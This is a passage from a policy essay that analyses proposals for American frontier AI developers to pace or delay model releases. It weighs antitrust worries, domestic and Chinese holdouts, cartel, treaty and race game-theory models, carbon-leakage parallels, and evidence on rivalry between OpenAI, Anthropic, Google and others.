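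Exclusive access also becomes harder to defend over time. Once comparable models are on general sale, attackers can use those, and withholding Mythos from a competitor protects nobody. Anthropic could answer most of the criticism by publishing its criteria for membership, admitting anyone who meets them, and ending the exclusivity once the security reason for it has gone. It would still have to persuade people who object to depending on its decisions at all. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, cited a sudden restriction on access to Anthropic's models as evidence that countries rely dangerously on a handful of companies. That conclusion suits the commercial interests of a Canadian developer, but it has some merit.

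### Who gains from an agreed delay

An agreed delay can help either the leaders or the companies behind them, depending on its terms. Suppose a leader finishes a model on January 1 and a follower finishes an equally good one on March 1. If each must wait three months after finishing, they release on April 1 and June 1, so the leader keeps its two-month advantage and can sell its older model for longer. If both must wait until June 1, they release on the same day and the leader loses that advantage. A ceiling on capability would be worse still for the leader, because it would stop the leader immediately but let the follower continue until it reached the same level.

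Karpf's point about who is winning is therefore strongest against an agreement that keeps companies in their current order. A company trying to protect its lead would be unwise to propose a ceiling. Still, any of these delays could give all the signatories a profitable break from competing.

### Testing the safeguards

Amodei answers the charge by saying that the rules he supports spare small companies. According to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026), he wrote in August that they exempt developers below set levels of revenue or spending on training and cover only the most advanced models. These limits address much of the complaint about cost, but they may not keep pace with the danger, because Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, The Decoder reports. The company therefore proposes to review the criteria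 every year and eventually to base them on capability.

A small company that built a dangerous model would then have the same duties as a large one. It would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. This seems right if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but the cut-off would stop protecting a small company just when its model became good enough to challenge the leaders.

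Open membership works better for common tests than for delays. *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that shared tests help small developers that cannot afford to build their own. The firm wants these projects to be open and run by a neutral body, with no exchange of prices or plans for future products. A start-up could then use a test suite that larger companies had spent a great deal to develop. The right to join a slowdown is worth much less to a company trying to catch up.

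a16z would also deny a safe harbor to collaborations among companies with market power in highly concentrated industries. This would suit the start-ups in which it invests, but it would leave out the leading developers, whose models are the main reason for wanting a safety agreement. Their agreements would not become illegal, since the ordinary rule of reason would still apply. They would, however, get no extra certainty from the government, and a16z wants exchanges about future innovation to remain "highly suspect", which would cover most conversations about pacing.

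Prior notice lets officials act before an agreement does harm, though the secrecy in the Schiff–Banks bill would keep excluded companies from using the notice. Government observers could stop a meeting about safety from turning into one about prices. They would probably find it harder to notice a biased test, because so many of the people who understand the tests work for the developers.

Outside evaluators have the expertise but may not be independent. The American Conservative objects that METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has ties to Anthropic through one of its funders, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic proposes that evaluators have no financial ties to the developers they examine, and that they be assigned so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one. Assignment matters because an evaluator with $200 million a year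 at stake, as in the Accenture contract, has a strong reason to please a client that can replace it.

An expiry date is a simpler protection against a lasting cartel, because the signatories would have to make their case again with newer evidence. The exemption should last less than the five years that the Defense Production Act allows, which would span several generations of models.

### American companies that stay out

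Size cut-offs and voluntary membership protect competitors by leaving some free to ignore the agreement. An American company outside it can then take advantage of the signatories' restraint, just as a Chinese one can. Clubic reports that Roger Alford, a former antitrust official, thinks the developers want an exemption because none wants to hold back alone while its rivals advance at full speed. The developers' public positions suggest that some might not hold back even with an exemption.

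Meta is the most likely holdout among the large companies. Mark Zuckerberg responded to Amodei's call without endorsing it. As Clubic paraphrases him, developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. He also distinguished between giving up on building better cars and declining to sell faster ones until they are safe. He seems to think that a company should hold back an unsafe model but that the whole industry doesn't need to slow down. His argument works best for dangers that fall on the customer, because a business has much less reason to avoid a model that serves it well but could help a stranger build a weapon.

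xAI might accept some terms and refuse others. Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal, but he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On that view xAI could sign a release hold but not a pacing agreement. If the others slowed their research and xAI did not, it could finish the period with the best unreleased model and use that model to help build the next one.

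Google's position is less clear. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported the proposal. Google nevertheless kept releasing frontier models through October and November. The two are consistent, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Meta, xAI and Google all signed the White House accord, but AI Central notes that the 308-word document contains no penalty for breaking it. Their signatures are therefore little evidence of whether they would accept a binding delay.

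An American holdout may also be a closer substitute for a signatory than a Chinese developer is. If a bank is waiting for a delayed Anthropic model, its lawyers may forbid it to send customers' data to a Chinese company, but it may already have a contract with Google and could start using Gemini within days. Customers who care mainly about price might prefer a Chinese open-weight model. How close a substitute the holdout is also depends on how good its models are. Alberto thinks the other developers will struggle to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, a short agreement between those two could work without Meta or xAI, but a long one would give Meta and xAI time to catch up.

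A domestic holdout does little to support the objection about China, because the American lead depends on the country's best developer, not its average one. It may be worse for safety than a foreign holdout. An American company that is close behind the signatories and has plenty of advanced chips can pass them soon after they stop. The most capable models would then come from the company least willing to slow down, and the signatories would have given up revenue for very little delay.

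### What can reach a domestic holdout

The signatories could punish a holdout by, for instance, agreeing not to supply it with computing power or access to their models. But this would be the kind of exclusion that critics of an exemption fear, and courts can condemn a joint refusal to deal under the per se rule. Only the government could put pressure on holdouts without a boycott.

Amodei prefers to regulate every American frontier developer because regulation covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as The American Conservative quotes him. Under a statute, officials could place evaluators inside Meta's offices, inspect its training records and fine it for breaking a limit. They can't do that at DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou. The Federal Trade Commission is relying on similar powers in its current investigation of AI developers. The commission plans to demand information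 from OpenAI and Anthropic and compel their executives to testify, according to AI Central.

Weaker forms of pressure also work better on American companies than on foreign ones. The government could refuse to buy AI from companies that reject a safety threshold, which would matter to an American developer with federal contracts but hardly to a Chinese one without any. People harmed by a reckless release could sue an American company and collect damages from its assets. Amodei has recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, but this can influence only companies that hire from the same pool. The government could ban a foreign developer's products from the American market, but the ban would not stop the developer's research or recall models people had already downloaded.

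A statute that binds domestic firms that stay out would also worsen the entrenchment problem. Small American developers above the cut-off would bear its costs, while Chinese competitors would escape at least the limits on research. Large American companies could then be shielded from start-ups at home, as Ferguson fears, and still lose ground to Chinese rivals. A high cut-off and publicly funded testing would reduce the risk of entrenchment but not the risk of losing ground to China.

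No such statute was close to passing in the autumn. Without one, the developers would have to offer terms that Meta might accept voluntarily. A safety threshold seems more promising than a general slowdown, because Zuckerberg's comparison with cars is consistent with refusing to sell a model until it is safe.

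## How an outsider gains from an agreement it has not joined

Meta and DeepSeek could both gain from a safety agreement that neither had signed. Economists have studied this kind of free-riding for decades, mostly in cartels and environmental treaties, and have found that outsiders can gain more from an agreement than its members do, while the members are still better off than they would be without it. Anyone who objects to an agreement because Chinese companies would benefit must therefore show that those companies' gain would leave the signatories, or the United States, worse off.

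### Two rivals and an outsider

Two hypothetical American developers, A and B, must each decide whether to test a new model fully or rush it out. The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits in billions of dollars, after allowing for accidents caused by rushing. A's profit is listed first.

| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

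Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by rushing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and earn 4 each, although they would earn 6 each if both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that binds both companies solves it and is worth 2 to each.

A Chinese developer that does not sign could pick up customers who are tired of waiting. If each signatory loses *x* in profit to this outsider, each earns 6 − *x* under the agreement, which is better than the 4 it would earn without one as long as *x* is less than 2. With *x* at 0.5, each signatory is still 1.5 better off, and the outsider gains 1 in total without testing anything.

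A company interested only in its own profit does not care who received the 0.5 it lost, but a government worried about China does. Suppose the government thinks that each dollar the outsider gains costs the country *e* dollars in security or influence. If *b* is what each signatory gains from mutual restraint before subtracting its losses to outsiders, the companies should sign when *b* > *x*, and the government should approve when *b* > (1 + *e*)*x*. In this example the government should approve unless *e* is 3 or more, which is more likely if the outsider gains a military capability than if it gains ordinary revenue.

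*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that competition between countries over advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would get, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a country might do better by holding back even without an agreement.

### Why cartel members put up with outsiders

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry of identical firms that all sell the same product. Some of them form a cartel and cut their output to raise the price. The others take that price as given and sell as much as they profitably can. An outsider always earns more than a member, because it enjoys the higher price without cutting its output. But the members also earn more than they would under competition, and each member's profit rises with the size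 of the cartel.

A cartel is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Write M(*k*) for a member's profit when the cartel has *k* firms, and F(*k*) for an outsider's. Stability then requires two conditions:

- F(*k* − 1) ≤ M(*k*), so a member that left would earn no more outside.
- M(*k* + 1) ≤ F(*k*), so an outsider that joined would earn no more inside.

d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some cartel size always meets both conditions if the number of firms is finite. In their worked example, that size is three whenever the industry has at least four firms. With five firms, and profits scaled so that each would earn 100 under competition, the three members earn about 110 each and the two outsiders about 121. A member that left would weaken the cartel, bring down the price and earn about 109. An outsider that joined would earn about 119. Nobody moves, even though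 the outsiders are doing better.

A member stays in an agreement because leaving would hurt it. In an industry of very many tiny firms, one firm's departure would not affect the price, so every member would want to leave. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, which should make an agreement easier to sustain.

In other ways the model fits AI badly. AI developers differ greatly from one another, and an outsider might undercut the signatories' prices instead of taking them as given. A release hold also delays a better product, whereas the cartel sells less of the same one. Most importantly, the cartel exists only to make money, and the model includes no accidents that it could prevent. If a safety agreement did raise its signatories' profits in this way, foreign free-riding would be little threat to it, but critics would be right to call it a cartel.

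### Treaties that no court enforces

Environmental treaties are a closer match, because their members are trying to prevent harm. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how much such a treaty can achieve when nobody can force a country to join or stay. An account from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) applies Barrett's model to ten identical countries that share a pollution problem.

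Each country's net benefit is *wQ* − *cq*²/2, where *q* is the country's own reduction in pollution, *Q* is the total reduction, *w* is the value of each unit of reduction to one country, and *c* sets how quickly the cost of reduction rises. A country acting alone chooses *q* = *w*/*c*. Members of a treaty with *k* signatories also count the benefits to one another, so each cuts *k* times as much as it would alone. Outsiders benefit from these larger cuts without paying for them.

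| Number of signatories | Net benefit to each signatory | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

The treaty stops growing at three members, because a fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out. The three signatories are better off than without a treaty, and the seven outsiders gain even more. All ten countries together get 57,200, compared with 38,000 with no treaty and 200,000 if everyone cooperates.

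Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties can do little when many countries share the problem. The figure of three signatories is less general, since other formulas for costs and benefits allow anything from no signatories to all of them. Barrett later found, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while as many as 200 can sustain it on others.

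Free riders also matter less when acting costs little compared with the harm it prevents. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, would benefit the United States by $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. The agency put the benefit at $1,373 billion even if the United States met the treaty's obligations alone, according to FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, but nobody has an estimate this favourable for an AI pause.

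The treaty model overstates how hard it would be for American AI developers to enforce an agreement among themselves. If Congress permitted one, they might be able to make it binding through contracts that American courts can enforce. Only an extension to China would have to hold without a court to enforce it. But the model also omits the danger that a foreign developer might respond to an American slowdown by speeding up, because it assumes that countries outside the treaty cut pollution by the same amount however many others sign.

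### Minimum participation clauses

Negotiators can try to attract more members to a treaty by adding a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only if a set number of countries join and lapses if membership falls below that number. Suppose the ten countries set the minimum at four, and exactly four join. A member that leaves ends the treaty and gets 3,800, instead of the 6,200 it would have earned outside a treaty among the other three. It does better to stay and receive 5,600.

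Some real treaties contain similar clauses. The FAO describes a fisheries convention among the United States, Canada and Japan that ends if any of them withdraws. A locust-control agreement among Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan ends when it has fewer than three members, unless the last two choose to continue it with the FAO's approval.

The threat to let a treaty lapse may not be credible. If one country left a treaty among all ten, the other nine could still get 16,600 each by keeping it in force. They would have little reason to let it lapse and accept 3,800 just to punish the deserter, and the deserter would know that. The FAO raises the same problem about agreements that rely on retaliation in later rounds, because after a breach everyone would gain by cooperating again.

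An AI agreement could require all the leading American developers to sign before any of them had to wait, which would reassure each company that it would not be slowing down alone. Also requiring the leading Chinese developers to sign would protect the signatories from foreign free-riding, but it would let any one of those developers block the agreement by refusing.

### Races to build the first powerful AI

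*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race for a technical lead, which the cartel and treaty models leave out. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

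A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its enmity toward the rival. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

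Armstrong and colleagues do not consider an agreement among only some of the teams, but their formula is easy to apply to one. Suppose the second team is also American, and the best Chinese team is 0.4 behind the leader. If the two American teams stop racing each other, the leader only has to stay ahead of the Chinese team, so it can raise its safety level to 0.4, which lowers the risk of disaster to 60 per cent. This example illustrates the reply that American developers race mostly against one another. The reply is much weaker if the Chinese team is only 0.12 behind, because the agreement then lowers the risk by just two percentage points.

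The race ends when one team wins, whereas real developers release models every few months and pay for the next one partly with sales of the last. Each team's capability is fixed, so a follower cannot learn from the leader. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the model assumes that this disaster harms every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In another race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on players that ignore safety procedures, so an outsider's recklessness would threaten the signatories much less.

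*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms can change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a constant rate, *g*. If the leading model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival's capability grows. Two firms that start level with safety research can sustain a safe pace without a binding agreement if the effective risk from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the risk is lower, they race.

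When one firm is ahead, it may slow down and let the other catch up, after which both hold back. The follower then has as much reason as the leader to avoid a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But they do not model a third firm, so they do not show what happens when two firms hold back and an outsider does not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, even about shared danger. In its model, the players keep racing no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because each fears coming second.

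The models also give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found the danger lowest when no team knew anyone's capability, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Their result is more relevant to an agreement, whose signatories need to know whether the others are complying.

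### Putting a figure on lost customers

Commercial free-riding is easier to calculate than a shift in national power. Let *L* be the sales that the signatories as a group lose because of an agreement. Let *d* be the diversion ratio to foreign firms, which is the share of those lost sales that goes to them. The foreign gain is then:

foreign gain = *L* × *d*

Suppose the signatories sell $100 billion of AI services a year and lose $4 billion of that because of a release hold. Foreign firms gain $0.2 billion if the diversion ratio is 5 per cent and $1.6 billion if it is 40 per cent. Customers spend the rest of the $4 billion with American companies that have not signed, spend it on something else, or keep it. A customer who moves from one signatory to another does not add to *L*, because the group has not lost the sale.

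The signatories lose $4 billion in either case, so the diversion ratio matters more to the government than to them. The loss and the diversion ratio are also likely to rise together. If Chinese models are good substitutes, more customers will leave during the hold, and a larger share of them will choose a Chinese model.

Revenue can understate how many customers have moved. If a business replaces $100 of American AI services with $10 of Chinese ones, the diversion ratio in dollars is only 10 per cent, even though the business has switched completely. A business that downloads an open-weight model may pay its developer nothing. Foreign firms can also keep gaining revenue after the hold ends. If they kept four-fifths of the diverted revenue from each year to the next, a first-year gain of $1.6 billion would eventually total $8 billion.

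### Carbon leakage

Climate economists have tried to measure a similar effect. When one region restricts carbon emissions, some of the polluting activity may move elsewhere. The leakage rate is the resulting increase in emissions elsewhere, as a percentage of the region's cut. For example, if the European Union cuts 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the rest of the world responds by emitting 50 tonnes more, the leakage rate is 50 per cent (Science Media Center Germany, 2025).

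*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed research on schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, estimates of the leakage rate ranged from about −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated rates for manufacturing industries in different countries. The median was about 3 per cent, but the average was 14 per cent because leakage was much higher in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals.

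Forecasts usually show more carbon leakage than researchers find after a policy takes effect, according to Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026), likewise reports that most studies of policies already in effect found limited evidence of leakage. However, Chen and colleagues cite signs that investment moved away from the European scheme and Chinese pilot schemes, and that electricity trade between American states caused some leakage.

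The estimates differ partly because the policies studied differ. Chen and colleagues found that covering another 10 per cent of world emissions lowered the estimated leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. In one study they cite, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the European Union's effort. Border tariffs and subsidies for domestic producers also reduced leakage. The estimates also vary with the type of model and with what researchers count. Some count only the production that moves abroad, while others also count the extra fuel that other regions burn if lower demand in one region reduces the world price.

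Leakage can even be negative, when cleaner technology spreads from the regulated region to the rest of the world. Each of these effects may have a counterpart in AI. Customers may move to outsiders, and signatories that train fewer models may leave more chips for others to buy. But outsiders may also adopt the signatories' safety methods, or slow down because the leaders give them less to copy.

The gap between forecasts and later findings is a reason to distrust confident predictions that China would gain whatever America gave up, but only a weak one. A steelmaker needs years to build a plant abroad, while some AI customers can change suppliers in days. Carbon is also simpler to add up because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so global emissions fall if the leakage rate is below 100 per cent. A dangerous AI capability may do much more damage in one developer's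 hands than in another's.

### When the outsider has the accident

An outsider can gain customers that the signatories lose, and it can also benefit from the signatories' safety measures. If American developers prevent a model from helping terrorists make a biological weapon, people in China are safer too. Chinese developers can also use any safety methods the Americans publish. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep their own advantages.

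In the same way, an outsider's accident can harm the signatories. The FAO cites Chernobyl as evidence that agriculture depends on the safety of nuclear power. An AI system that escaped control in one country could likewise damage networks in another. An agreement that made every American model safe would not prevent that.

Suppose that over some period American developers have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and Chinese developers have a 5 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5 per cent. A safety agreement that cuts the American risk to 4 per cent lowers the total to 8.8 per cent, provided that nothing changes in China. If the Chinese developers hurry to exploit the delay and their own risk rises to 11 per cent, the total returns to almost 14.6 per cent, and the signatories have slowed down without gaining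 any safety. The Chinese risk has to more than double to cancel the agreement's benefit. If the Chinese developers slow down instead, the total risk falls by more than the signatories planned.

### The quantities that decide the matter

The objection depends on three quantities that cannot be estimated from these models alone. For commercial free-riding, the most important is diversion, meaning how many customers would choose a Chinese AI model, which surveys or market data can help to estimate. For strategic free-riding, it is the size of the American technical lead and how much of it Chinese developers could close while the Americans waited. The burden of each term on the signatories matters in both cases, because outsiders can gain little from a term that places almost no burden on the signatories.

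## Whom the American developers are racing against

When a developer decides how long to test a model, it doesn't yet know which customers it will lose by delaying the release. The pressure to cut the tests short therefore depends on which rivals it fears, and the companies' releases, policies and internal decisions are better evidence of those fears than sales figures.

### Who has held the lead

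Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that American companies have developed every model at the top of the index since 2023. It also publishes the models' release dates, from which readers can work out how long each company stayed at the top.

| Company in first place | Model that took the lead | Date | Weeks in the lead |
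|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 50 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 12 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | 29 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 31 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 26 |
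| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | about 12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – |

OpenAI led for about four-fifths of the period before Astra, and Meta and xAI never led. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* shows more turnover, with 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and the summer of 2026 and a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. But that count treats each model separately, and in eight of the 17 changes one OpenAI model replaced another.

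Some of these leads were too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 of a point, far less than the margin of error on either score. Which model leads can also depend on the task. In September 2026 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by three points on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page listing one researcher's findings. By early November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reportedly taken first place, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

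The leader has most to fear from the company in second place, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. By Epoch's scores, the second-place company has been American for almost the whole period. The exception was DeepSeek, which held second place for five weeks, from the release of R1 on January 20, 2025, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1 scored three points below OpenAI's o1 and higher than any model Google or Anthropic had released by then.

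American developers that trail OpenAI and Anthropic have more reason to worry about China. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored about three points above the best model that Google, Meta or xAI had released by then, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still ahead of it. The claim that American developers race mostly against one another therefore fits those two companies best.

### Launches on the same day

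IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI* recounts that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour. OpenAI's model set a record on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's fell just short of the previous record. OpenAI may have timed its release to spoil Anthropic's announcement, but releasing a finished model a few hours early does not mean testing it less.

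Companies can share release dates by chance. Epoch lists eleven release dates for each company between August 2025 and July 2026. If both had picked their dates at random from 250 working days, they would have shared half a date on average, with about an 8 per cent chance of sharing two or more. They shared two, the other being August 5, 2025. This is suggestive, but the companies may prefer the same days of the week. Anthropic and DeepSeek also released models on the same day in September 2025.

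OpenAI and Anthropic again launched models within hours of each other on September 22, 2026, ten days after Amodei's essay. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, wrote that the companies were supposed to be slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, asked whether this was a race to the bottom. The launches look more like a price war than a race for capability. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna as Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* reported that OpenAI offered the two GPT-6 models at half the promotional price of their predecessors. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 performed roughly as well as its existing Fable 5.1 on most tasks and cost 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5 on typical work. Companies that had agreed to pace capability could still compete on price.

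OpenAI's reaction to Google in late 2025 is better evidence. Two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro took first place, Altman told his staff in a "code red" memo to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later and returned OpenAI to the top. Altman was writing to his own employees, so he had no reason to exaggerate the threat from Google to influence officials. However, OpenAI's executives said they had been working on GPT-5.2 for months, and the memo doesn't prove that anyone shortened the model's safety tests.

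### Rivals in the safety policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

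The clause does not distinguish between American and foreign developers. An American rival could trigger it, but an open-weight model seems more likely to, because anyone who runs a copy can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. In a test reported in October, it used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

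If OpenAI decided that a model like this met the condition, it could easily keep its own safeguards stronger than ones that users can remove, so the main constraint would be the limit on overall risk. In this way, a Chinese release could lower American safety standards even if no customer switched to it.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to stop developing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Frontier Voices' *Competition*, an unsigned web page, describes the new version as dropping the policy's core pledge. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

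A company's lead is its distance from its nearest competitor, so this condition would almost always depend on an American competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic were two points apart on Epoch's index in September, so neither had much of a lead, regardless of what DeepSeek or Moonshot was doing. But if every leading American developer agreed to stop, the nearest competitor that hadn't stopped would probably be Chinese, and the condition could become a reason to leave the agreement.

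Anthropic's new policy limits what the company promises but still allows it to wait. Anthropic delayed pre-training in November even though Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had scored its best model and OpenAI's equally a few days earlier. Competitive pressure evidently leaves a company some discretion to delay, at least for six weeks.

### Customers, staff, chips and capital

When an American AI developer shows restraint, an American rival can gain business that no Chinese developer could win, such as a Pentagon contract. According to Frontier Voices, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 because the company would not let the military use Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Altman told his staff that OpenAI shared these limits, then made a deal with the Pentagon the same week. Frontier Voices adds that OpenAI accepted terms the Pentagon had refused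 to offer Anthropic, so it is unclear how much OpenAI conceded.

Researchers also move between American developers. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, left for Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another American start-up. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing researchers who want to work on the best models. Chinese companies compete for some of the same people (Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist in 2025), but researchers who leave usually join another American company.

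American export controls keep Chinese developers out of much of the market for the best chips, so OpenAI and Anthropic bid for computing capacity mainly against other American companies. Parekh puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895 billion and its annual sales at $81 billion. He puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion and its annual sales at about $70 billion. By these figures, each company has promised to spend roughly eleven times its current annual sales on computing.

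These financial commitments complicate the case for an agreement. They give developers a reason to take customers from their rivals, and an agreement might moderate that competition, but developers would still have to pay their bills if every rival waited. Even a company with no competitors would want to sell its newest model quickly if it owed that much.

Investors add to the pressure against delaying a model, whether alone or jointly. They can easily compare Anthropic and OpenAI. Parekh describes Anthropic's value as public and OpenAI's as private, which suggests that Anthropic had already listed its shares by late November. If only one company delays a model, its shareholders will notice. They might not welcome a joint delay either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* links about 40 per cent of the American stock market to expectations about AI,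 and those expectations do not depend only on which developer wins.

### What employees said

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the statement, that they wanted the option of slowing down and did not ask anyone to use it yet.

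The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote about it. Mowshowitz quotes estimates that nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. He noticed that xAI was missing.

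Seventy people added comments, and several blamed commercial rivalry. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition was constraining all developers "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets brief attention after an incident, and then the race resumes. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, saw pressure on developers to cut corners.

Others were more worried about competition between countries. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported the letter but did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced. His colleague Alex Zhao thought that coordination among American developers was feasible and might even be easy, but that it would not address the much larger threat of an arms race with China.

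The letter is good evidence that people inside competing companies feel pressure to hurry, but weaker evidence of where that pressure comes from, because the text attributes it to companies and countries together and the signatories were a self-selected minority. The letter was also not entirely independent of the signatories' employers. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

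### When Chinese releases changed American plans

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of a Chinese model unsettling American developers. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI wrote that R1 had matched OpenAI's o1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost, though R1 scores somewhat lower than o1 on Epoch's own index. A week after the release, Altman called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

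It is hard to find a frontier release that OpenAI clearly brought forward. Its o3-mini came out on January 31, eleven days after R1, and scored higher. But Altman had said on January 17, before R1 appeared, that o3-mini would be ready in a couple of weeks. R1 may have influenced OpenAI's decision to offer the model to free ChatGPT users, which Altman announced only after R1 came out.

OpenAI next set a record on Epoch's index with o3 in April, twelve weeks after DeepSeek released R1. It took about two weeks to regain first place from Google that spring, and about three weeks in December. These dates do not suggest that Chinese competition made OpenAI move faster at the frontier than American competition did, but the comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek never took first place and a company can release only what it has nearly finished.

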